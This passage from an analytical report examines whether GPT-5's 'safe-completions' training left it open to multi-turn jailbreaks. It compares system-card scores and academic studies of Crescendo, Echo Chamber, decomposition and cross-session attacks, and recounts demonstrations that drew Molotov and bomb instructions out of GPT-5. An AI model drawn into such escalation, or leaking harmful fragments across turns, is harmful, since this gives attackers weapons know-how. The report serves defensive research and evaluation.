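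| gpt-5-thinking | 0.974 | 0.954 | 0.865 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.967 | 0.934 | 0.860 |

The August model's StrongReject score was now 0.683, although in October it had scored 0.926 in one category and between 0.942 and 0.967 in the other three. Those four scores can't average as low as 0.683, so OpenAI must have changed the test, perhaps by choosing more effective jailbreaks or grading more strictly. The lower score therefore doesn't show that the chat model got worse after launch, and GPT-5.1 Instant's 0.976 can't be compared directly with the 0.978 that gpt-5-main had earlier scored on abuse and hate.

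Comparisons within the November table are more reliable. The August chat model failed 31.7% of the time, about 12 times as often as gpt-5-thinking. The October update cut that to 15.0%, and GPT-5.1 Instant failed 2.4% of the time. The August figure is the most relevant of OpenAI's results to NeuralTrust's quick success against gpt-5-chat, because it shows that a close relative of that model failed on almost a third of a set of known jailbreaks without any clever storytelling.

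But the result doesn't show that safe-completions caused the problem, because OpenAI had trained both the chat model and gpt-5-thinking with the method, and only the chat model did badly. Safe-completions may work less well in a model that can't first reason about what to leave out, or the chat model may have been weak for an unrelated reason. OpenAI didn't include GPT-4o in the November test, so it's also unclear whether an older chat model trained to refuse would have done better.

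GPT-5.1 Instant's improvement is similarly difficult to explain because OpenAI didn't separate the effect of further safety training from that of the model's new ability to decide when to reason before answering. The model matched gpt-5-thinking on StrongReject, a test of known jailbreaks, but had a higher failure rate on violent illicit requests in long conversations (8.2% against 4.6%).

### Multi-turn jailbreak tests in 2026

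OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published in July 2026, describes a jailbreak test whose attackers "probe, adapt, and escalate over the course of a conversation". OpenAI based the attackers' strategies on its own red-teaming. Grading depends on whether an answer meaningfully facilitates harm, the standard OpenAI adopted with safe-completions.

OpenAI reports what it calls the worst-case defender success rate. The attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model succeeds only if it withstands all of them. This is much stricter than an average because it accounts for retries. OpenAI plots the result against the number of attempts, much as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends.

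GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, did about as well as its recent predecessors. OpenAI called the results "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the test. It also ran the test without the public product's additional safeguards. The lack of clear progress is still notable, given how quickly StrongReject scores had improved the previous autumn.

Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported results from a fixed set of jailbreaks and an adaptive multi-turn test. For the fixed set, OpenAI used AI models to write attacks on earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. This partly answers the objection that a model may do well on known jailbreaks because its developer trained it on them. The multi-turn test also used attackers that were new to Astra, and Astra did better against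 them than earlier models had.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement. The results suggest that models can become considerably harder to jailbreak through conversation, but they cover later models and don't show how GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o.

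These figures can't be compared with the scores from 2025. GPT-5.1 Thinking, for example, scored 0.860 on nonviolent illicit requests in its own addendum, 0.837 when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, and 0.990 in the GPT-5.6 system card. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test conversations change over time, and that it may be testing a later version of an older model.

At GPT-5's launch, OpenAI based its safety claims mostly on the reasoning model. In an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it now runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because those account for the vast majority of use.

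OpenAI still uses the term "safe completion", though with a somewhat different meaning. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI still called its main safety score not_unsafe. For Astra, it lists the equivalent tests under "Safe Completions" and calls the score the "safe completion rate", which measures whether the model's responses and actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies. A flat refusal also complies, so a high rate doesn't show that OpenAI still uses its 2025 reward formula. OpenAI continues to measure helpfulness alongside safety, and it reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 while refusing fewer harmless ones.

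OpenAI's safety tests also consider users' intent again. The company introduced safe-completions partly because a single prompt is a poor guide to what a user wants. It now tests Astra on conversations about violence and self-harm in which single messages typically don't reveal a harmful aim, but the whole conversation may. It runs some of these tests with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. A similar system might have connected Tenable's opening request for a weapon with the history questions that followed.

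## Academic experiments with multi-turn attacks

Outside researchers had been running adaptive multi-turn tests since at least 2024, before OpenAI reported one in its GPT-5.6 system card almost a year after GPT-5's launch. They usually have one AI model attack another on each task in a list of harmful tasks, and a judge, typically also an AI model, decides which attacks succeeded. Like the batch tests by outside firms, these experiments count failures as well as successes, but researchers can also change one part of an attack at a time to see what makes it work.

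In most of these experiments, multi-turn attacks succeeded less often on GPT-5 models than on older OpenAI models. But the success rates vary greatly depending on the number of attempts, which judge is used and how partial answers are counted.

### Crescendo before safe-completions

In their original manual tests of Crescendo, Russinovich and colleagues tried ten tasks on seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The attack worked in 69 of the 70 combinations, although a filter then caught two of Gemini Pro's answers. It succeeded on all ten tasks against GPT-4, which predates safe-completions.

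The researchers also automated the attack. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, cite Crescendo success rates on a standard benchmark's tasks of 98.0% for GPT-4 and 100% for Gemini Pro. When NeuralTrust ran Crescendo against GPT-4.1, it succeeded on only 2 of 12 tasks. GPT-4.1 may have been harder to jailbreak, but NeuralTrust also used only a small selection of tasks from that benchmark, and a different judge. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, gives similar reasons for not comparing published multi-turn success rates. The studies also differ in how many turns they allow, which version of a model they attack and when they stop, so comparisons within a single experiment are more reliable.

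One comparison suggests that a defense against single messages may not protect a model in conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 3 protected by "circuit breakers", which had cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks of up to ten turns still succeeded 54.2% of the time. The automated scorer didn't always agree with the researchers' own definition of success, so the true figure may differ, but the gap is very large. The same caution applies to OpenAI's launch scores on StrongReject.

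### NeuralTrust's Echo Chamber trials

Alobaid and colleagues automated Echo Chamber and ran it against seven models on 12 tasks covering violence, hacking, fraud and misinformation. For comparison, they also ran Crescendo and a well-known persona prompt, which is a single fixed message telling the model to play a character without rules. Echo Chamber succeeded 45.0% of the time, Crescendo 28.6% and the persona prompt 9.5%.

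Four of the seven models came from OpenAI:

| Model | Echo Chamber | Crescendo | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50.0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.5% | 25.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 18.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 16.7% | 25.0% | 0% |

The percentages imply one trial per task, so each is based on only 11 or 12 trials. Pooling the two models in each generation helps a little. Echo Chamber succeeded in 12 of 23 trials on the GPT-4.1 models and 4 of 23 on the GPT-5 models, a gap that would occur by chance only about 3% of the time if the trials were independent. Crescendo succeeded in 5 of 24 trials on each pair. In this experiment, the GPT-5 models, which had safe-completion training, resisted Echo Chamber better than the GPT-4.1 models did and Crescendo equally well.

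The new training may not have caused the improvement, because GPT-5 mini and nano also reason before answering, and the GPT-4.1 models don't. The researchers didn't test the full-size GPT-5 or the chat model that the firm had jailbroken in August, so their results give little indication of how often that attack would have worked.

Echo Chamber got all seven models to design a weapon for an assassination, the only violent task that succeeded on either GPT-5 model. A judge might accept a fairly vague design, whereas a recipe has to include specific details. The bomb-making task failed on GPT-5 nano and has no result for GPT-5 mini.

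That missing result is one of four in the Echo Chamber trials. The researchers say the attacking model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes refused to write attacks, which may explain the gaps. If all four counted as failures, Echo Chamber's overall success rate would fall to 42.9%, still well ahead of Crescendo's. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge and one of the seven targets, and NeuralTrust was comparing its own invention with a rival's. But the firm published its code and reported that Crescendo did better on the fraud tasks, by 66.7% to 50.0%. Echo Chamber's overall rate is also much lower than the figures NeuralTrust gave in June 2025.

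The researchers also carried out Echo Chamber by hand on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, with up to four attempts at each of three tasks per model. The attack succeeded in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Every model produced a racist manifesto and an article against vaccines, and all but GPT-4.1 gave instructions for making a Molotov cocktail. The researchers attribute that one failure to "moderation", but they don't explain whether the model itself refused or a separate filter blocked the attempt.

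The Molotov jailbreak of GPT-5 in August added storytelling, so comparing it with this failure doesn't show that the newer model was weaker. The automated trials compare the two generations more fairly, and the GPT-5 models did better in them.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4o under the same rules

A larger comparison also favors GPT-5. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five multi-turn attacks on GPT-5, GPT-4o and two Llama models, using 159 harmful tasks. The attacks were Crescendo, Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker, Foot-in-the-Door (which builds on small requests the model has already granted) and X-Teaming (in which several AI agents plan and carry out the attack together).

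The inventors of these attacks had each tested them with their own limits and their own judge. Zhang and colleagues first ran the attacks with those original settings, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then counted an attack as successful only if three different judges agreed. Finally, they kept that rule and also limited every attack to ten exchanges.

| Attack | GPT-5: original limits and judge | GPT-5: original limits, three judges | GPT-5: ten exchanges, three judges | GPT-4o: ten exchanges, three judges |
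|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 19.0% | 18.3% | 67.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 20.8% | 11.3% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 25.8% | 10.7% | 19.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 17.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 37.7% | 25.2% | 59.8% |

Under the original scoring, Chain of Attack had the highest success rate against GPT-5, at 81%, and Crescendo had the lowest. Under the strictest rules, Chain of Attack's success rate fell to 11%, which placed it third, behind Crescendo in second.

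Every attack succeeded less often on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o, whichever rules the researchers used. Under the strictest rules, Crescendo's success rate on GPT-5 was just over a quarter of its rate on GPT-4o. This is the best outside evidence that GPT-5 was not generally easier to lead into harmful answers than its predecessors. If safe-completions had introduced a serious new weakness to multi-turn attacks, it should have appeared in these results, unless some other improvement in GPT-5 outweighed it.

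"GPT-5" here probably means the reasoning model, as in SPLX's scan, not the chat model that NeuralTrust attacked. Zhang and colleagues warn that results for commercial models may reflect safeguards around the model as well as the model itself. They didn't test two versions of GPT-5 with different safety training.

To find out which part of an attack matters most, the researchers swapped parts between attacks one at a time. The method of writing the next message made the biggest difference. Revising a message after a refusal and deciding when to retry or start again had smaller effects. The two strongest attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message in response to the target's last reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. The researchers suggest that adapting to the replies may explain much of a multi-turn attack's effectiveness.

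Results for GPT-5 from another benchmark are much harder to interpret because the two models used as judges disagreed. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,389 scripted multi-turn attacks, then generated another 880 with a different target model and tried those on GPT-5. The success rate was 32.4% according to Llama Guard and 54.9% according to GPT-4o-mini. The gap was far wider for CoSafe, an older collection of attacks, where Llama Guard classified 0.6% of the attacks on GPT-5 as successful and GPT-4o-mini classified 51.9% as successful.

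The researchers compared both kinds of judge with human reviewers, but not on GPT-5's answers. The GPT-based judge agreed with the reviewers 91.3% of the time on answers from GPT-4.1-mini, but only 13.4% of the time on those from a small DeepSeek model. Since a judge that works well on one model can apparently be nearly useless on another, neither figure for GPT-5 deserves much confidence.

### Whether the turns themselves matter

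Multi-turn attacks might succeed simply because they give an attacker several chances. According to Alobaid and colleagues, *Multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem*, a 2025 paper by Yang and colleagues, argues that some of these attacks may do little more than resample, which means asking again until the model happens to comply. If so, the gradual build-up in NeuralTrust's and Tenable's conversations may have mattered less than it seemed.

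In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) directly tested how the earlier messages in a conversation affect an attack's success. They wrote 1,000 five-message scenarios about illegal activities and sent each final message twice, once after the four earlier messages and once alone. Including the earlier messages raised the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 28.9% to 43.9%. The increase was larger for GPT-4o (27.4% to 59.4%) and GPT-4o mini (0.7% to 33.5%).

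The conversation therefore does affect the answer, but on these tasks it affected GPT-5's answers less than GPT-4o's. One would expect the opposite if training a model to give partial answers made it unusually vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. But in 500 further scenarios that asked the model to defend offensive views, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o with the conversation included, at 84.6% against 66.0%. The earlier messages made little difference there, adding 5.8 percentage points for GPT-5 and subtracting 7.8 for GPT-4o.

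Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest a defense they call "pretext stripping", in which a safety system rechecks the last message without the earlier conversation. This could have helped in their tests, where the last message openly named the illegal activity. It would probably have missed NeuralTrust's attack, where the last message asked only about the needs of fictional characters.

Several other results suggest that an attacker doesn't need a conversation. Ha and colleagues took 537 successful multi-turn jailbreaks written by people and automatically condensed each into a single message. Against GPT-4o and three other models, the condensed versions succeeded 70.6% to 95.9% of the time and beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points.

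That comparison may favor the single messages. The researchers condensed each conversation in three ways and, for their combined score, counted whichever version did best, so the single message had three chances to succeed and the conversation had one. They also replayed the conversations from a script, whereas a human attacker would have adapted to each model's replies. Because people had to hold the conversations before anyone could condense them, the study shows that an attacker can often turn a multi-turn jailbreak into a single message, but not that they could have found it without first holding a conversation.

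Early successes also suggest that some multi-turn attacks don't depend on a build-up. *ADVERSA* (2026) describes 15 attacks of up to ten rounds, five each on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four succeeded, three of them in the first round. The fourth was against GPT-5.2, which refused outright in the first round and gave way in the second, after the attacker changed its approach. That resembles Tenable's exchange with GPT-5, but it is a single case.

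The best evidence against the resampling theory comes from *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 45 multi-turn attacks and also reports experiments. On four models, it compares a direct request, the same request repeated with slight rewording after each refusal, and a Foot-in-the-Door conversation of similar length. On GPT-4o, the direct request succeeded 12% of the time, the repeated request 18%, and the Foot-in-the-Door conversation 71%. On the other three models, repeating the request raised the success rate by two to four percentage points, while the Foot-in-the-Door conversation raised it by 39 to 62.

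But persistence within one conversation isn't the best way to test resampling, because each refusal stays in the context and may make the next one more likely. An attacker who is resampling can open a new chat after each refusal. Li and colleagues therefore showed that gradual escalation works better than persistence in the same chat, which doesn't establish that it works better than resampling. They also didn't test any GPT-5 model.

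In a second experiment, they varied the order of the messages on seven open models. On four of them, escalating in order worked better than either shuffling the messages or keeping the conversation mild until the final request, by a wide margin on Llama 3 (82% against 48% and 46%). On the other three, one of the alternatives did just as well. On balance, the result supports the researchers' view that deliberate organization matters, but for some models any related conversation seems to have been enough.

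Fresh attempts help, but only up to a point. Song and colleagues repeated attacks up to ten times. On Llama 3.1, Llama Guard classified 7.0% of one older set of attacks as successful on the first attempt and 33.6% as successful within ten. If each attack had a 7% chance on every attempt, about 52% would have succeeded within ten. The shortfall suggests that some attacks kept failing however often the researchers repeated them, so an attacker who keeps failing may have to change the attack.

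Song and colleagues also report that the advantage of conversations over single messages grows with the number of turns. However, they used a different program to write the single messages, and they had chosen conversations that succeeded against other models. When they instead wrote new attacks for 50 unfamiliar tasks, the attacks on Llama 3.1 succeeded 20.8% of the time with two to six turns, 14.8% with seven to ten turns, and 8.0% with a single request. On the other two models, longer conversations did slightly better than shorter ones.

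Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, come closest to explaining why the evidence seems to conflict. They deleted the earliest messages from successful multi-turn attacks and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation, where the target model wrote new replies. On average, about half the messages were enough to achieve as much as the full attack had. For 111 successful five-message attacks, the average was 51%. More than half of the two-message attacks needed only the last message.

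The researchers add that the deleted messages may still have been necessary for finding the later ones. An attacker learns from each reply what the model will accept and uses that to write the next message. Once the attacker has the right message, the exploration that led to it is no longer needed. A shortened attack also gets new replies when it is tested, so it may do well partly by luck.

More turns can still help an attacker by giving them more time to search for an approach that works. In the same study, a five-turn X-Teaming attack on GPT-5.6 Luna, a later OpenAI model, succeeded on 13.8% of tasks. Continuing the failed conversations for another five turns raised the total to 22.0%. The five-turn rate was higher for Gemini 3.8 Flash (46.5%) and Llama 3.3 (80.5%).

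On this evidence, the turns in a multi-turn attack matter mostly because they help the attacker find and build the right context. NeuralTrust's last message to GPT-5 would have made little sense on its own, because it referred to a story the model had already written. But an attacker who had that story might have been able to paste it into a new chat and ask the same question, much as Bullwinkel and colleagues did with whole conversations on Llama 3.

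### Counting partial answers

A judge that can only mark success or failure must count a partial answer as one or the other. This choice is especially important for GPT-5, because OpenAI trained it to give partial answers.

*MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by sorting answers into five categories. "Compliance" gives the harmful help requested, even if it adds warnings. "Partial compliance" is incomplete but still usable. An "indirect refusal" avoids helping without openly declining, for instance by discussing the ethics of the request. The other two categories are direct refusals and replies with no usable content.

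The experiments tested several attacks on six models, including GPT-4o but not GPT-5, with 200 harmful goals and up to ten turns per attack. The table shows each attack's most compliant answer across all six models.

| Attack | Full compliance | Partial compliance at most | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 28.5% | 44.1% | 27.5% |
| Violent Durian | 27.5% | 8.7% | 63.8% |
| PAIR | 74.8% | 18.1% | 7.1% |

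How dangerous Crescendo appears depends on whether partial compliance counts as success. If only full compliance counts, Crescendo succeeds about as often as Violent Durian, an attack that pressures the model from its first message. If partial compliance counts too, Crescendo succeeds twice as often (72.6% against 36.2%).

The results for GPT-4o are particularly relevant to the suspicion about safe-completions. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse, but Crescendo's gradual attack got full compliance from it on 28% of the goals and at least partial compliance on 73%. GPT-4o often gave incomplete but usable answers, so such answers weren't new with GPT-5, although OpenAI's later training may have changed how common they are and how much they reveal.

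PAIR's success is also relevant to the dispute about turns. PAIR rewrites a single message after each failure and sends it without any earlier conversation, so it is closer to repeated guessing than to gradual persuasion. With the same ten-turn limit, it got full compliance far more often than Crescendo did. But Crescendo's result depended heavily on the attacking model. On a subset of 50 goals, replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker raised Crescendo's full-compliance rate from 25% to 69%, while PAIR's rose from 69% to 83%. GPT-4o's limitations as an attacker may therefore explain some of the apparent weakness of gradual attacks.

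People also find it difficult to say where partial compliance ends and full compliance begins. Two annotators independently labeled 50 answers, and Wang and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was only moderate (0.56) on whether an answer was fully compliant, and somewhat better (0.69) on whether it was at least partly compliant. The researchers therefore prefer the broader measure when the exact boundary is in doubt.

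The automated judge, GPT-5.2, applied the full-compliance label too often. It caught 94% of the answers that people had labeled full compliance, but people agreed with only 58% of its full-compliance labels. The published rates of full compliance may therefore be too high.

Lenient judging could also distort comparisons between GPT-5 and older models. In MT-JailBench, the judge that came with Chain of Attack made GPT-5 look almost as easy to jailbreak as GPT-4o, with success rates of 81.1% and 92.5%. When all three judges had to agree, the rates fell to 20.8% and 49.1%. GPT-5 may have given more answers that were harmful enough for the lenient judge but not for the others, as one might expect from a model trained to give partial answers. But the pattern is much weaker for the other four attacks, and absent for ActorBreaker, so it may be due more to that judge than to GPT-5.

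Even a five-category scale can miss gradual extraction. The judge in MUSE received the attacker's goal and the model's current answer, but none of the earlier conversation. If an attacker got a different piece of the same instructions from each of four answers, the judge could label each one partial compliance, and the attack would never count as a full success. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such harm.

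## Whether safe partial answers can add up to an unsafe one

GPT-5 resisted multi-turn attacks better than GPT-4o in most comparisons, but declining with partial answers could still help an attacker much more than bare refusals would. Each partial answer could contain some of the restricted content, and the attacker could combine them afterwards. Or the answers could contain nothing dangerous but make the next request look like a natural continuation.

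A model that judged each answer perfectly on its own would stop an attack that escalates step by step, because it would withhold the last answer, which is dangerous by itself. It could still miss an attack that spreads dangerous information across several answers, none of which is dangerous alone.

### Eight details, two at a time

Suppose a harmful procedure has eight essential details, and a model may reveal up to two in any one answer, because two are too few to be useful. An attacker asks four questions about different parts of the procedure. Each answer stays within the limit, but together the four answers contain all eight details. If the limit applied to the whole conversation, the model would reveal two details in its first answer and none after that.

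A rule of refusing harmful-looking prompts does no better if all four questions look innocent. It also doesn't limit how much any one answer can reveal, so one broad, innocent-looking question could draw out everything at once. The numbers here are illustrative, and OpenAI's policy isn't based on counting details.

| Rule | Questions | Details after one answer | Details at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
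| At most two details per answer | Four narrow ones | 2 | 8 |
| Refuse if the prompt looks harmful | Four narrow, innocent-looking ones | 2 | 8 |
| Refuse if the prompt looks harmful | One broad, innocent-looking one | 8 | 8 |
| At most two details per conversation | Four narrow ones | 2 | 2 |

If one of the four narrow questions does look suspicious, a refusal-trained model rejects it and reveals six details in total. A model trained to give partial answers might reveal one of the two missing details, for a total of seven. Graded refusals therefore reveal more on questions that a refusal-trained model would have rejected, but less on questions that it would have answered too fully. Multi-turn attackers work hard to make their questions look innocent, so the second effect may matter more.

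OpenAI's training resembles a limit on each answer, because the reward depends on the prompt and the final answer and favors detail up to the safety boundary. OpenAI reports no limit on what several answers may reveal together, though one may have existed in practice. If the prompt included the earlier conversation, a reward model could have penalized an answer that supplied the last missing piece, but OpenAI doesn't describe training it to do so.

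The example also assumes that acceptable answers contain different pieces of the procedure. OpenAI meant its partial answers to be high-level, and four general overviews of the same subject might mostly repeat each other. An attacker who collected them would have a good general account of the subject but still not know the quantities. The danger is greater if each answer is meant to be general but includes something specific.

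### Measuring what an attacker learns

The worry about combining answers is older than safe-completions. *LLM Censorship* (2023) described "mosaic prompts", in which a user asks for harmless components in separate chats and assembles them into something the model would have refused to provide whole. Its example was ransomware, software that criminals use to lock a victim's files. Many of its functions are ordinary code, though the user has to know how to put them together.

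Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a way to measure this. They distinguish an attacker who wants a model to write a forbidden text from one who wants to learn a forbidden fact, however many innocent-looking answers it takes. A jailbreak test suits the attacker who wants the text, because the model either produces it or doesn't. Learning comes in degrees, so the researchers measure how much more confident the attacker becomes in the correct answer to a dangerous question. If *p*₀ is the attacker's confidence before the conversation and *p*₁ the confidence afterwards, then

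leakage = *p*₁ × log(*p*₁ ÷ *p*₀).

If an attacker's confidence in an answer rises from 10% to 90%, the score is 1.98, using natural logarithms. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but scores only 0.02, because the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer. The score covers everything the attacker has read, so several harmless-looking answers can have a high score together.

To test the idea, Glukhov and colleagues had a small AI model break dangerous multiple-choice questions into innocent-looking ones, put those to a larger model and use the replies to choose an answer. They compared this "decomposition attack" with PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a single message. With a Mistral model as the attacker, decomposition scored 0.95 for leakage on biology questions and PAIR scored 0.43. On chemistry, the scores were 0.48 and 0.32, a gap small enough to be chance. With a Llama model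 as the attacker, decomposition scored clearly higher on both subjects. It also set off the safety filters less often.

These results show that fragments can help someone pick the right option from a short list. Following a laboratory procedure is much harder, and the experiment didn't test whether fragments would be enough for that.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that if the expected leakage from each answer is at most ε, then *k* answers together leak at most *k*ε, plus a term for any dependence between the answers. A provider that can't tell which questions belong together must therefore allow less leakage per answer when it expects more questions. To keep the total at or below some amount *E* when the answers are independent, it needs ε = *E* ÷ *k*.

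One defense that meets such a limit is to return the model's answer only some of the time and a blank otherwise. The eight details can loosely serve as units of leakage. If a single answer can reveal two details and the provider will tolerate a total of two over four questions, the allowance is half a detail per question, so the system may answer each question with a probability of only one in four. If the provider expects 40 questions with the same total, that probability falls to one in 40. This limits only the average leakage, so in the four-question case an attacker would still get all four answers about once in 256 attempts.

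This protection also makes answers less useful to honest users, who get the same blanks. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defense that limits leakage, not just random blanks, also limits what a legitimate user can learn, unless that user wants a different kind of knowledge. A student of the Winter War and someone who wants to make a Molotov cocktail ask about many of the same facts, so it is hard to inform one without informing the other.

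The theory doesn't favor refusal training over safe-completions. A blank refusal leaks nothing, but a refusal-trained model leaks a great deal when it misclassifies a dangerous question as innocent and answers it in full. The theory's most pessimistic conclusions apply when the provider can't connect the questions. Within a single chat, the provider can see what the model has already revealed and prevent it from revealing more, without withholding answers at random.

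### Partial answers as pieces

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether partial answers can be combined into a harmful one, in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*. They used a model stripped of its refusals to turn each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral-sounding questions. The target model answered each question in a separate session, and the stripped model combined the answers into a plan for the original goal. Four AI judges then compared plans built from different targets' answers and chose the one that would give more practical help.

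| Target model | Hard refusals | Partial refusals | No refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.80% | 19.23% | 78.97% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.07% | 4.97% | 83.97% |
| Average of all eight models | 3.18% | 7.17% | 89.65% |

GPT-5.2, a successor to GPT-5, had the highest rate of partial refusals. It declined at least part of a question more often than DeepSeek-Chat did (21% against 16%), yet its answers remained competitive with other models' for building a harmful plan. Liao and colleagues call this "the critical failure mode", in which a model can recognize a risk and still reveal useful fragments. The judges tended to find the plans built from DeepSeek-Chat's answers less harmful, which the researchers connect to its hard refusals, since these left little to combine.

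This is the best evidence that graded refusals help gradual extraction, but it isn't strong. GPT-5.2 answered almost four of every five questions without refusing at all, so an average set contained about four ordinary answers and one partial one. The ordinary answers may have supplied most of what the plan needed. Liao and colleagues don't report testing this by combining only the ordinary answers. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-Chat also differ in many ways besides how they refuse.

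The same study found that, within the Qwen and Gemma model families, larger models could give the attacker more useful answers to the same questions. If this is right, gradual extraction may become easier as models improve, even if developers don't change how the models refuse requests.

### Partial answers as steps

*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) provides the most useful experimental evidence on steps, in a medical setting. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, on 500 scripted conversations each. The user describes a serious illness, says they plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for help with medication, then asks two follow-up questions. An AI judge labeled each reply safe, unsafe or "leaky". A leaky reply disclosed relevant information about medicines but didn't recommend a treatment or explain how to take or obtain one.

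The third reply was unsafe in 93 of 258 conversations (36%) when the first was safe and the second leaky, and in 131 of 1,092 (12%) when the first two were both safe. Unsafe replies were more common after partial answers, as one would expect if partial answers worked as steps toward them. But a weaker model or a harder scenario could also produce both a leaky reply and a later unsafe one. The judge also agreed with physicians much less on leaky replies than on safe or unsafe ones.

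A partial answer usually wasn't necessary, though. Of the 2,915 conversations with a safe first reply, 1,789 later turned unsafe, and in 1,696 of those the model went directly from a safe reply to an unsafe one. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe guidance later in 67.4% of the conversations it had begun safely. Some of the most effective follow-ups presented the question as educational, much as Tenable's history student did. The users followed a script, so they couldn't exploit what the model had just written.

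Jamil and Schmitt counted both refusals and general warnings as safe, so their results don't show whether a blunt refusal holds up better than a helpful one. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) gives some reason to think it might. The researchers inserted a refusal at different points in the record of an attack, and the model complied less often wherever they put it. A refusal may therefore also protect a model later in the conversation. However, an attacker can remove the refusal by starting a new chat, or by editing the refused message where the interface allows it.

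### How the two demonstrations fit

NeuralTrust's attack is poor evidence for either use of partial refusals, because the published conversation contains none. Jordà describes steering the story to minimize "triggerable refusal cues." The earlier replies contained no pieces of the procedure for the tester to collect. They did serve as steps toward the final reply, but a refusal-trained model would presumably have written them too, since a survival story is an ordinary request.

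A method that judges outputs should, in principle, have coped with this attack better than refusal training, because instructions are just as usable when a fictional character follows them. The user's messages were a poor place to look for the danger. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested a detector that read only users' messages and gave each conversation a suspicion score. Looking at one message at a time, it did no better than chance at telling successful Crescendo attacks from ordinary chats. Looking at three messages together, it did worse than chance, rating the ordinary chats as more suspicious. The unsafe material typically appeared in the model's replies, which the detector never read.

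GPT-5's final answer to NeuralTrust therefore looks like a failure to judge or control a single output. Either the model didn't treat the passage as instructions because it was part of a story, or it could have recognized the problem but wrote the passage anyway. Research on GPT-5.4 suggests the second can happen. Uppaal and colleagues took dual-use prompts that models had answered unsafely, showed each model the prompt again without its answer, and asked whether it called for a full answer, a limited one or a refusal. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although it had given unsafe detail the first time. The tests used single messages and a later model, so they only hint at what went wrong in August 2025.

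Such a failure would still count against safe-completions, but the cause would be that the model applied the method poorly, and partial answers may not have contributed. Similar attacks had also worked on refusal-trained models.

Tenable's conversation fits the suspicion better, because the tester took up GPT-5's offer of some history. According to Tenable, GPT-5 gave details of the materials in answer to the third of four questions and the full guide in answer to the fourth. The answers became steadily more specific, and an attacker who had stopped after the third would already have had part of the recipe. But the last answer was reportedly complete in itself, so the tester didn't have to assemble anything from the earlier ones, which served mainly as steps toward it.

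OpenAI had foreseen almost exactly this route. It used a historical bomb recipe as an example of dual use, including in the instructions for the classifier that sorted its test prompts by intent. GPT-5's last answer broke OpenAI's rules even when read alone, so a grader could have caught it without reading the rest of the conversation.

Safe-completions may have contributed the offer to discuss history. The tester learned from this offer which related subject GPT-5 would discuss, and could ask the next question as an acceptance of the model's own suggestion. But attackers had already used the historical approach without such an offer. A refusal-trained GPT-5 might also have taken the student's question as innocent and given the whole recipe one message sooner.

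Neither demonstration is a clear case of several safe answers adding up to an unsafe one. Glukhov and colleagues draw a similar distinction between multi-turn jailbreaks such as Crescendo and decomposition attacks. The jailbreaks still try to make the model produce a forbidden text, so an output filter could block them more easily.

### Limits that cover a whole conversation

The obvious remedy for gradual extraction is to judge the whole conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) uses the term "conversational risk accumulation" for a series of acceptable exchanges that together become unsafe. The system it proposes tracks how far the subject has drifted, how much sensitive information has built up and whether the model is becoming more compliant. It would probably have detected at least the growing compliance in Tenable's conversation, where GPT-5 went from refusing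 to giving a full recipe within a few messages.

Li and colleagues argue that a monitor can detect gradual escalation if it reads the whole chat, but that it must link several chats to detect an attacker who splits a task between them. They ran experiments only on attacks within one conversation, and they base their argument for linking chats on an analysis of how attacks spread across chats work.

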